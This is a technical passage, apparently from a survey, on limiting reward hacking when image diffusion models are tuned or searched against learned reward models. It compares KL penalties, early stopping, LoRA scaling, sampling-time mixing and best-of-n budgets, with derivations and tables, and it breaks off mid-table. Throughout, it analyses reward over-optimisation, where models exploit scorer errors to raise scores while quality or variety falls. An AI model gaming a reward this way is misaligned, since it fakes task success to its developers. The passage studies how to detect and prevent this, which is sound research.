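Jena and colleagues penalize the difference between the noise predicted by the fine-tuned network and the noise predicted by the base network. In a sampler that adds noise, the difference between the two networks' means at each step is proportional to the difference in predicted noise, so the exact KL penalty has the same form but with a separate weight for each step. Jena and colleagues weight every step equally, so their sum is no longer in nats and no longer bounds how far the images have moved. It still penalizes the fine-tuned network for departing from the base network's predictions, which may be enough in practice.

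### The bias from fixed starting noise

Even the exact penalty misses the reward-tilted target, because of the starting-noise bias that *Adjoint Matching* identified. For each starting noise x_T, the best that the model can do is to tilt the images it can reach from there:

p(x_0 | x_T) = p_base(x_0 | x_T) · exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_T).

Here Z(x_T) is the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) over the base model's images from that noise. Averaging over all starting noise gives

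p(x_0) = p_base(x_0) · exp(r(x_0)/β) · E_base[ 1/Z(x_T) given x_0 ].

The first two factors give the target distribution. The last factor should be constant, but it is larger for images that come from starting noise that tends to produce low-reward images. Suppose half of all starting noise leads only to images with reward 0 and the other half only to images with reward 1. At β = 0.5, 88% of images in the target distribution would have reward 1, but only 50% of the penalised model's images do.

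In a noise-free sampler, each starting noise x_T leads to a single image, so there are no alternatives to reweight by reward, and the exact optimum is the base model itself. The bias disappears if the sampler adds so much noise that the finished image no longer depends on x_T. In Liu and colleagues' notation, this requires a = √2, or about 1.41. They used 0.7, which gives about a quarter of the required variance. Raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 didn't speed up learning, and raising it further degraded the images until training failed. With only ten denoising steps in training, removing the bias this way may be impractical.

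The bias leaves the model closer to the base model than the target is, at least in the example above. It probably doesn't cause reward hacking, but it means β has no exact meaning in practice, and developers have to tune it by trial and error.

### The case that a penalty is just early stopping

The claim comes from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured hacking without paying people to rate every output. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting point.

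With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(k₁ − k₂·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(k₃ − k₄·log d).

For both methods, the gold score rises and then falls as d increases, with peaks at d = k₁/(2k₂) for best-of-n and d = exp(k₃/k₄ − 1) for reinforcement learning. The constants k₁ to k₄ depend on the proxy. With larger proxies, optimisation could go further before the gold score fell.

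Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty only changed how far a run went along the same gold curve, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance would have worked as well. This is plausible because the KL-regularised objective maximises the proxy reward at a given distance without using the gold reward. The researchers cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

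How well KL penalties and early stopping work may also depend on the kind of errors the reward model makes. The proxy reward models were trained on the gold model's labels, so their errors came from limited data and model size. Image reward models can have other kinds of errors. The aesthetic predictor, for example, doesn't take the prompt into account.

Black and colleagues cited this finding when they trained DDPO without a KL penalty and picked the last checkpoint before the images visibly got worse. Choosing by eye depends on who is looking and which prompts they check. The viewer also has to notice the fault, which is easy for pure noise but harder for a gradual drift toward cartoons.

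### What DPOK's tests show

Fan and colleagues tested the KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the target and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the held-out reward. They trained on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", with and without the penalty, and scored 50 images from each model. The model trained with the penalty scored high on both rewards, while the one trained without it could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

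This shows the penalty can help, but the test didn't include an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run, so it doesn't address the dispute. Black and colleagues' small check for over-optimisation comes closer, because it repeated the set-up of Fan and colleagues' main experiments but left out the KL penalty. The images still looked good after 20,000 reward queries, which is how many images Fan and colleagues used. On these prompts, stopping in time seems to have worked reasonably well.

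With the KL penalty, DPOK also raised ImageReward and aesthetic scores on larger sets of prompts. On 104 prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. On 183 prompts from DrawBench, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. DPOK reports no unpenalised run for comparison on either set.

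The effect of a KL penalty also depends on which images it is measured on. Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on a fixed set of the base model's images and gives more weight to those with high scores. Adding a KL penalty to the supervised method reduced some faults but generally lowered ImageReward scores. They attribute this to the fixed images. The supervised method measures divergence only on images made before training began, whereas DPOK measures it on images the current model has just made, so its penalty can act on a new kind of image as soon as it appears.

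### Flow-GRPO's case against equivalence

Liu and colleagues say that KL regularisation "is not empirically equivalent to early stopping". They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty, and tuned β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. β was 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. The table shows the score on each training task, followed by five checks on DrawBench prompts.

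| Training reward | KL penalty | Training score | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
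| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The paired runs have nearly equal training scores, unlike those in most comparisons of this kind. On GenEval and text, the unpenalised models did worse than the base model on all five checks. The penalised models stayed close to the base model on the aesthetic score and DeQA (a measure of image quality) and improved on the other three. This is the best evidence that a KL penalty can prevent hacking without giving up the reward.

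Liu and colleagues' comparison of penalised and unpenalised runs is weaker evidence against early stopping. GenEval accuracy can't exceed 1, so an unpenalised run may reach 0.95 and then keep losing image quality while its score hardly changes. A fair test would compare the image quality of the penalised model with that of the first unpenalised checkpoint to reach 0.95. Their table includes no such checkpoint, and they base their claim on training curves for the three tasks. The penalised runs also took longer to reach the same reward.

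The PickScore runs show the same loss of variety that Wang and colleagues saw. The models trained with and without the penalty had nearly the same held-out scores, but without the penalty the outputs converged on one style. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty prevented this, but they support the claim with example images and give no measure of diversity.

A KL penalty should be good at preventing a model's outputs from collapsing into near-copies. Halving the spread of the output along one independent direction adds about 0.32 nats to the KL divergence, and near-copies lose spread in thousands of directions, so the total penalty is very large. Dropping nine of ten equally common styles adds much less, so a penalty that keeps the pictures from becoming copies may still allow most of the styles to disappear.

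The KL penalty may matter more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because GRPO's only other restraint, clipping, can have little or no effect. Wang and colleagues found that clipping almost never restrained Flow-GRPO's updates toward high-scoring images. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) adds that clipping has no effect when every update uses fresh images from the current weights, because the importance ratio is then always 1. But Wang and colleagues also recovered part of the lost quality by repairing the clipping, without a KL penalty, so some of the damage in the unpenalised runs probably came from the training algorithm.

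*Flow-DPPO* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as discouraging reward hacking, and adds that it reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. The drop in general image quality after GenEval training could be partly forgetting, because the GenEval prompts are short templates about objects and the reward does nothing to maintain the model's other skills. A penalty would help with forgetting even if the reward model had no errors to exploit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hacking still occurs on certain prompts with the penalty on.

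### DRaFT's three-way test

Clark and colleagues compared a KL penalty, early stopping and LoRA scaling, training on HPSv2 and using PickScore as the held-out reward. LoRA scaling did better than the other two.

However, their KL term covered only the last denoising step. Bounding how far the images have moved requires summing the KL over all steps, and a penalty on the last step restrains the earlier ones only indirectly, through the shared weights. The result is therefore fair evidence that LoRA scaling works better than early stopping, but poor evidence against a full KL penalty. HPSv2 and PickScore may also share errors.

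LoRA scaling and early stopping both move the model back toward the base. Early stopping selects a checkpoint on the path that training took, while scaling follows a straight line in weight space between the base and the final model, so it can reach models that training never passed through. Scaling is not guaranteed to give better results, but it lets a developer try many scaling factors on one finished model without having saved any checkpoints.

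### Is hacking inevitable without a restraint?

Clark and colleagues see reward hacking as a sign of flaws in the reward. Jena and colleagues argue that it would happen with any reward. If the model can represent any distribution and training maximises only the expected reward, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Letting β go to zero in the reward-tilted target gives the same result. The argument also holds for a reward model with dropout, which on average is another fixed reward.

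But Jena and colleagues' proof concerns variety, while reward hacking also involves quality. With a perfect reward, the single remaining image would be excellent. The proof also describes where unlimited training would end, not how soon the damage begins, so it doesn't rule out early stopping. Perhaps its most useful lesson is that a reward that scores each image separately can't measure variety, so the variety has to come from somewhere else, such as a KL penalty or the base model.

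### The cost of choosing a KL weight

A KL weight must be chosen before training, and the right value varies from model to model. Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with DRaFT on PickScore and HPSv2, using eight values of the KL weight λ from 0.1 to 50. SDXL gave good images at λ = 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each run took 32 H100 GPU-hours, so trying all eight values on one model and reward took 256 GPU-hours.

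A very large λ should keep the model close to the base model, where the penalty is zero, so the breakdown looks like unstable training. The penalty's gradient may have been too large for the learning rate.

Jena and colleagues also object that the KL penalty restrains every denoising step equally. They think a restraint meant to preserve variety should be strongest in the early steps. The exact KL penalty for flow models, however, penalizes changes in those steps least.

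Their other objection, which they call reference mismatch, is that the base model may differ from what people want in ways that training should correct. In an example from Fan and colleagues, Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey for the prompt "Four roses" because a whiskey brand has that name. Fine-tuning on ImageReward produced the flowers and raised the score from −0.52 to 1.12. A KL penalty discourages this correction just as it would discourage a harmful change.

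But the experiments are limited as a test of KL penalties in the same way as Clark and colleagues'. Jena and colleagues trained with DRaFT-1, which trains only the last step, and passed the penalty's gradient back only through that step.

### LoRA scaling as a penalty on the weights

LoRA scaling replaces the fine-tuned weights with

θ = θ_base + s·θ_LoRA,

where θ_LoRA is the change that training made and s lies between 0 and 1. Jena and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this is equivalent to training with a penalty. Suppose the training loss near the fine-tuned weights θ* is a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix H. Add a penalty for distance from the base weights, measured with the same curvature:

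(θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + α (θ − θ_base)ᵀ H (θ − θ_base).

Setting the gradient to zero gives θ = (θ* + α·θ_base)/(1 + α). This is equivalent to scaling the LoRA weights by s = 1/(1 + α), so halving them corresponds to α = 1.

The argument holds only if training has reached a minimum and the bowl around it extends back to the base model. A DRaFT run stopped before it collapses meets neither condition. The derivation explains why scaling behaves roughly like a penalty, but it can't be used to predict which value of s will remove a particular fault.

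### Mixing the two models during sampling

Jena and colleagues propose Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which leaves both sets of weights as they are and mixes the two models' predictions at each denoising step:

prediction = γ(t)·f_base(x_t, c, t) + (1 − γ(t))·f_θ(x_t, c, t).

At the start of denoising, γ is 1, so the base model determines the layout. It then falls to 0, so the fine-tuned model finishes the picture. The user can choose how quickly γ falls without retraining, but most steps need predictions from both networks, which can nearly double the computation per image.

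Jena and colleagues compared the restraints by plotting the training reward against how well each model preserved the base model's variety. They measured variety using 40 prompts, with 50 images per prompt. Because FID also rises when a model changes its style without losing variety, they added their own measure, spectral distance, which compares the spread of the base and fine-tuned models' images and ignores shifts in their average.

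Jena and colleagues found that, for models trained on PickScore, AIG gave more variety at a given reward than either LoRA scaling or the KL penalty. Its advantage was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty after PickScore training, while the KL penalty seemed better after HPSv2 training. Clark and colleagues had found LoRA scaling better after HPSv2 training, but they judged by a held-out reward rather than by variety. Both studies applied the KL penalty only at the last step, so neither settles which restraint is better.

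In a study with more than 1,500 votes, 36 participants also compared sets of nine images from AIG and from unrestrained DRaFT. They preferred AIG for diversity and quality, and it did no worse at matching the prompt. The study didn't compare AIG with LoRA scaling or a KL penalty, so it shows only that AIG is better than no restraint.

AIG's schedule limits what it can fix. Jena and colleagues note that AIG assumes a high-reward image lies close to each kind of picture the base model would make. This is usually true of style but often false of object counts and positions, which the early steps determine, and AIG didn't improve prompt match much. AIG should also be weak against faults that arise late in denoising, such as unnatural texture, because the fine-tuned model is almost unrestrained in those steps. For example, models drifted toward a cartoonish look, and on prompts that asked for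 photographs, AIG had a slightly lower CLIP score than LoRA scaling.

### Changing the KL weight after training

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, try to imitate a model trained with a different KL weight. The idea follows from the reward-tilted target. If a model has reached the target for price β, then dividing its distribution by the base model's gives exp(r(x)/β), up to a constant. Raising that ratio to the power λ changes the price to β/λ, so

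p_{β/λ}(x) ∝ p_base(x)^{1−λ} · p_β(x)^λ.

Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting λ = 0 gives the base model. Values in between correspond to a stronger KL penalty than the one used in fine-tuning.

Computing this for finished images is impractical, so DeRaDiff applies the formula at each denoising step. When both models' Gaussians have the same variance, the result is a Gaussian with that variance and the mean

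μ = (1 − λ)·μ_base + λ·μ_β.

This is AIG with a mixing weight that stays constant during denoising. The imitation is approximate because applying the formula at each step isn't the same as applying it to the finished images, and because a real fine-tuned model never quite reaches its target. Above λ = 1, which corresponds to a weaker penalty than in training, the images start to show faults like those of reward hacking. Manujith and colleagues warn that the variance may become invalid there. That can't happen when the two models have equal variances, so the faults more likely come from pushing the mean beyond what either model predicts.

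DeRaDiff could save a lot of compute, because training SDXL at a single KL weight (β) took about 336 GPU-hours. The researchers trained it at six weights, from β = 500 to 10,000, and tested how closely DeRaDiff could reproduce each model's average PickScore from a model with a lower β. The average error was 0.00036, on scores of about 0.23.

DeRaDiff's average error is small, but the five models with β of 1,000 or more all had PickScores between 0.2308 and 0.2314. Guessing 0.2311 for each of them would have given an average error of about 0.00017, half of DeRaDiff's. The scores therefore can't show that DeRaDiff reproduces the effect of a particular KL weight. Only the model trained at β = 500 scored clearly lower, at 0.2273.

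Manujith and colleagues also tested whether DeRaDiff can undo hacking. They took three SDXL models trained with weak penalties, which they describe as hacked to different degrees, and used each to imitate a healthy model trained at β = 2,000. They measured FID between each set of images and the healthy model's images for 1,000 prompts. A lower FID means a closer match. The last column gives the λ that each imitation requires.

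| Model | FID before | FID with DeRaDiff | Reduction | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250, severely hacked | 72.98 | 50.71 | 30.5% | 0.125 |
| β = 500, moderately hacked | 61.61 | 47.13 | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| β = 750, mildly hacked | 50.04 | 48.43 | 3.2% | 0.375 |

The two worst models improved substantially, and the example pictures recovered much of their normal colour and detail. The mildest case hardly changed. All three ended with an FID between 47 and 51, part of which may come from using only 1,000 images, since FID is biased upward in small samples.

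To repair the severely hacked model, DeRaDiff uses a λ that gives the base model seven eighths of the weight at every step, so much of the improvement may come simply from using the base model again. The table has no FID for the base model alone, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of fine-tuning remained after the repair.

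## How does a search budget compare with a KL penalty?

In KL-penalised fine-tuning, the weight β determines how far the model can move from the base model before the penalty outweighs the gain in reward. Best-of-n has no penalty, but its budget n limits how far its outputs can move from the base model's distribution. When scores are roughly normal, a small n and a large β allow about the same divergence, measured in nats. If a few images get extreme scores, best-of-n is much safer than fine-tuning.

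### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n multiplies an image's base probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of base images that score no higher. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen images:

KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u].

For one draw from the base model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a u below v only if all n do, which happens with probability v^n. Its density is therefore n·u^(n−1), and

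E[log u] = ∫₀¹ log u · n·u^(n−1) du = −1/n.

This gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at 16, 3.17 at 64 and 5.93 at 1,024. Once n is large, each further nat multiplies the number of candidates by about 2.7. The reward model doesn't appear in the formula, so best-of-16 moves 1.84 nats whether it selects for beauty or for small files.

The formula is exact only if no two samples ever have the same reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that earlier papers on language models were wrong to treat it as exact in general. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs. Even if best-of-n always returns the better one, its divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They proved that the formula is an upper bound for models with finitely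 many outputs. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to continuous outputs such as images.

Ties occur with image rewards that mark each image right or wrong, as GenEval does. If half of the base model's images pass for some prompt, best-of-16 moves 0.69 nats from the base model, instead of the 1.84 it would move without ties, and best-of-1,024 moves hardly any further. The extra search wastes compute but does no harm. In an unpenalised fine-tuning run, however, the weights can keep drifting after nearly every image passes.

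### Best-of-n and tilting at the same distance

Suppose that, for one prompt, scores under the base model follow a standard normal distribution. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probability of an image with score r by exp(r/β), up to normalisation. The scores then follow a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 1/β. Its KL divergence from the base is 1/(2β²), so a divergence of D nats raises the average score by √(2D). The gain from best-of-n is the average maximum of n standard normal draws.

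| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from tilting at the same KL | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 0.40 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 3.44 | 0.29 |

Gains and β are in standard deviations of the reward. Best-of-n achieves 91% to 94% of the gain from tilting, so the two methods have similar average scores. A developer who is comfortable with best-of-16 could start with a β of about half a standard deviation, although real training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

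A better training algorithm can approach the gains in the tilting column but can't exceed them. Mroueh proves that if the base scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance σ², any method whose KL divergence from the base model is D nats raises the average score by at most √(2σ²D).

Best-of-n and exponential tilting also have similar effects on true quality in at least one set of language-model tests. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured the highest gold reward reachable with reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons, M. For both methods, this maximum grew in proportion to √(log M). Gao and colleagues had found differently shaped curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Since ideal tilting behaves like best-of-n, some of that difference may come from how reinforcement learning approaches its target rather than from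 the target itself.

### What happens when a few scores are extreme

Suppose that, in the normal example, one base image in a million has a fault that the reward model scores eight standard deviations above average. Best-of-64 returns such an image at most 64 times in a million, or 0.0064% of the time. Tilting by the same 3.17 nats returns one about 17% of the time.

The gap arises because best-of-n uses only the ranking, while tilting uses the size of the score. Making a one-in-a-million image appear 17% of the time adds only about 1.9 nats of KL divergence, and each appearance brings a reward of eight standard deviations. If the penalty were set without allowing for the flaw, at the β = 0.40 that matches best-of-64 in the table, 96% of the images would have the fault.

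*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* analyzes KL penalties in general. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score under a KL penalty while its true quality stays at the base model's level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimizing the score under the penalty also improves true quality.

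A KL penalty could avoid much of this problem if the reward were each image's percentile instead of its raw score. Weighting each image by exp(λu), where u is its percentile, makes the top image about λ times as likely when λ is large, with a KL divergence of roughly log λ − 1 nats. At 3.17 nats, this makes any image at most about 65 times as likely, which is almost the same limit as for best-of-64. Best-of-n's protection against rare exploits therefore comes from ranking, and a KL penalty on ranked rewards would provide it too.

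### How far fine-tuning goes on this scale

Published results allow a rough estimate of how many candidates search would need to match DRaFT. The estimate requires the standard deviation of HPSv2 scores among images for one prompt, which has to be inferred from best-of-50 results. In Zhai and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, choosing the best of 50 images raised HPSv2 from 0.278 to 0.321. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so if scores are roughly normal, one standard deviation is about 0.019.

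DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084, or 4.4 standard deviations. Best-of-n would need roughly 100,000 candidates per image to match that gain, which would put its KL divergence from the base model at 10.5 nats. Mroueh's upper bound on the reward gain at a given KL divergence implies that DRaFT-LV diverged from the base model by at least 9.7 nats.

The estimate of n is very sensitive to the standard deviation. It falls to about 1,500 if the standard deviation is 0.025 and rises to about 50 million if it is 0.015. The two studies also used different prompts, and HPSv2 scores are unlikely to follow a normal curve so far from the mean.

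The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.33 for the LAION aesthetic score on animal prompts. Applied to Lee and colleagues' results, also on animals with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it gives these estimates:

| Result | Gain in standard deviations | Least possible KL (nats) | n needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, 100 epochs | 2.1 | 2.1 | about 30 |
| DDPO, 400 epochs | 4.3 | 9.4 | about 80,000 |
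| DRaFT and DAS | 5.5 | 15 | about 35 million |

After 100 epochs, DDPO had done little damage and was no further from the base model than an ordinary search could go. By 400 epochs, it had moved much further than any practical best-of-n search could. Distance alone doesn't determine the damage, though, because the same minimum distance applies to DRaFT and DAS, and only DRaFT lost variety and prompt content.

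### Gradient steps have no such formula

Fifty gradient steps can move the noise a short or a very long way, depending on the step size and the slope of the reward. In the earlier example, an exploit needs a noise pattern with a strength of 10. If an optimiser adds 10 to the pattern's strength in every starting noise, it shifts the noise distribution by 10 standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of 10²/2 = 50 nats from the original. Best-of-n would need about 10²² candidates to reach the same divergence. If the optimiser instead sets the strength to exactly 10 every time, the divergence is infinite, although the images might look much the same.

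Equal search budgets can produce very different amounts of optimisation. Zhai and colleagues ran best-of-50 sampling alongside direct noise optimisation (DNO) with 50 iterations. Best-of-50 gives a KL divergence of 2.9 nats from the base model. DNO raised the aesthetic score by about 11 standard deviations, which would take at least 60 nats if the scores were normally distributed that far out.

Limiting the number of steps still helps, because the noise patterns that Ye and colleagues saw in DNO's images grew as the steps increased. But users have to choose the limit by looking at results.

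### More particles approach a fixed target

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for bounded rewards, the method's output approaches the reward-tilted distribution as n grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Raising n therefore improves the approximation without changing the target distribution. Adding particles has the same effect in Feynman–Kac steering and DAS.

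Suppose again that 1% of base images have a flaw worth five extra points and that all others score the same. With 1,000 candidates, ordinary best-of-n returns a flawed image almost every time, while soft best-of-n at β = 1 levels off at 60%, the share of flawed images in the target distribution. With only four candidates, neither method can return a flawed image more than 4% of the time.

A small particle budget can restrain a search by keeping it from fully reaching a bad target distribution. With a large budget, only the KL weight β restrains it. If the method finishes by returning its highest-scoring particle, β no longer caps the selection pressure, because adding particles keeps increasing that pressure.

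*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested whether softer selection helps in robot control. It compared four temperatures with 75 candidates, and none was best for both safe task completion and constraint violations under every type of scoring error. Softer selection reduces the harm from overrated candidates, but it also discards some whose high scores were accurate.

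### One budget for every prompt

Best-of-n shifts the output distribution away from the base model by the same number of nats on every prompt, apart from ties. A KL penalty applies the same weight β to every nat, so the distribution shifts further on prompts where the score can improve more. If scores for a prompt have standard deviation σ, the optimal shift is σ²/(2β²) nats. When β is set so that the shift is 0.64 nats for a prompt with σ = 1, as in best-of-4, the shift for a prompt with σ = 2 is 2.5 nats, about the same as in best-of-34.

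That can be useful if the larger spread reflects real differences in quality. It is harmful if the spread comes from larger reward model errors on that prompt, because the diffusion model then moves furthest where the reward is least reliable.

Training code usually reports KL as an average over prompts, which can hide a large divergence on a few of them. Mroueh's version of the alignment problem also limits only the average. Across 100 prompts, an average of 0.64 nats could mean 64 nats on one prompt and none on the rest. Best-of-n guarantees the same limit on divergence for every prompt, but a developer who relies on a penalty should check the divergence on individual prompts.

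### How true quality rises and falls with n

A developer can't tell from any of these distances where to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies that question for language models. It compares best-of-n with an auction, where the winning bid tends to overestimate the item's value. It defines the hacking threshold as the budget beyond which true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising.

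Their method for finding it, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u and estimates the average true reward q(u) at each percentile. Best-of-n then has a true reward of

V(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition for a peak:

∫₀¹ q(u)·(1 + n log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

The middle factor is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n), which is the 94th at n = 16, and negative below it. Increasing n moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it, and the peak is at the n where this shift stops helping.

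The peak can come early. Suppose that a sample's true quality equals its score percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the very top scorers are exploits with a quality of zero.

| n | True quality if the top 5% are exploits | True quality if the top 1% are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.51 |

The best budget is 4 in the first case and 9 or 10 in the second. When the share δ of exploits is small, the best budget is about n = 1/√δ. This is much smaller than n = 1/δ, the budget at which the candidates include one exploit on average.

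Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 generated answers to one summarisation prompt. They set true reward equal to the proxy except among the top scorers, where they reversed the relation. Under best-of-n, true reward rose and then fell as n increased. When the reversal applied to the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

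In a second, more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on a larger reward model's preferences, then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They deliberately corrupted 25% of the training labels for some of the proxies. HedgeTune found the peak in true reward when hacking appeared. It returned the base model when a proxy always disagreed with true reward. They later reported similar results on the question sets MMLU-Pro and GPQA with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

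HedgeTune can also tune best-of-Poisson, which sets n for each prompt to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. Best-of-n jumps from 0 nats at n = 1 to 0.19 at n = 2. The Poisson average can take any non-negative value, so best-of-Poisson can reach the levels in between. When rewards are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson stays within 0.007 nats of the optimal tilt with the same average reward. Converting scores to percentiles makes them uniform, so best-of-Poisson with percentile scores also approximates the safer, rank-based penalty described above.

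### Is a single peak inevitable?

The theorem in Khalaf and colleagues' paper doesn't establish that true reward must rise and then fall, though they call this pattern inevitable. Under the theorem, true reward either changes in one direction or has one turning point, so it could improve steadily. The theorem is also too broad, because they state it for any bounded true reward. Suppose that only images between the 14th and 61st percentiles, and between the 98th and 99.5th, are good. The chance of choosing a good image is then 49% at n = 1, 14% at n = 10, 47% at n = 100 and under 1% at n = 1,000. This curve has two turning points, so a search for a single root could settle on the wrong one.

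Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) give a sounder condition in *Whether or Where?*. They prove that V(n) can't have more turning points than q(u), the curve of true quality against percentile. So if quality has a single peak across percentiles, it has at most one peak across budgets. A reward model can have good average accuracy and still fail in the top 1% of scores, where nearly half of all best-of-64 choices come from.

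Gui and colleagues also work out which reward-model errors make quality decline as search increases. Independent normal errors never do. With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, quality reaches a plateau. With still heavier tails, it eventually returns to the base model's average. If the errors are normal but largest for bad outputs, quality can end below the base model's. This last case seems plausible for images, since reward models are probably trained on few strange pictures, but Gui and colleagues tested only text and simulated scores.

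In practice, the researchers rarely found a decline. They examined 65 combinations of task, base model and learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and every failure was in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, they hid the question from one reward model. The best budget fell from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 accuracy was six percentage points below its peak. This decline disappeared when they marked the question as missing instead of leaving it out, so the reward model may have reacted to the unfamiliar format. An image scorer that ignores the prompt has a similar handicap, but the comparison is loose.

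### Choosing n for images

A developer could apply the same test to an image generator. The first step is to make a pool of m images for each of several hundred prompts, score them with the reward model, and have people rate them. One pool then gives the result for every budget up to m. If the images are in order of score, the chance that the k-th lowest wins a random draw of n is

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n),

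where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the human ratings by these chances gives V(n) without generating any more images.

Gui and colleagues choose the cap on half of their data and check it on the other half, which guards against picking a peak that arose by chance. They also warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool. A flaw that occurs in one image in 10,000 is invisible at m = 64 and begins to matter only when n reaches the thousands.

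People would have to rate tens of thousands of images, so a vision-language model might have to rate most of them instead. Its errors would then affect the choice of n. Rating images one at a time would not reveal a loss of variety, so the developer should also measure diversity at the chosen budget.

*From Curiosity to Caution* tries to make a large n safe by changing the score. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction fails, the method subtracts a penalty from the answer's score because the answer is probably unusual. In its language-model tests, true performance kept improving as n grew. For images, such a penalty should work against strange textures but not against a common cartoon style, which the network would have learned as typical.

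### What image studies have tested

Image studies offer much less evidence about where the peak lies. Ma and colleagues' best-of-96 search on FLUX.1-dev raised Gemini's grade for every reward, at a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats from the base model. Because this result covers only one budget, we can't tell whether 16 candidates would have done even better.

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, come closer to a full curve, although they vary the strength of a tilt and not a number of candidates. Their method, AlignGraft, takes a small model before and after fine-tuning and adds the difference between its two predictions to those of a larger frozen model:

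v = v_large + w·(v_small, tuned − v_small).

The weight w works like 1/β, so a larger w means a weaker KL penalty. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, as w increased from 0.5 to 8 under guidance from a model trained on PickScore, the aesthetic score, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1 all rose and then fell. GenEval, which measures composition, also rose and then fell under guidance from a model trained on GenEval, while text accuracy rose to a plateau. The preference and composition scores peaked at w between 2 and 4.

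Xie and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation. The evidence only partly supports this, because PickScore, the training reward, fell too. The method had probably stopped following the reward, perhaps because the larger model produces half-denoised images on which the small model's predictions are unreliable. The result is still useful for setting w, but it doesn't show when search starts to hack the reward.

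### What each image costs

Fine-tuning uses a fixed amount of compute once, while search uses extra compute for every image. The figures below come from different studies, models and GPUs, so they give only orders of magnitude.

| Method | Paid once | Cost per image, relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
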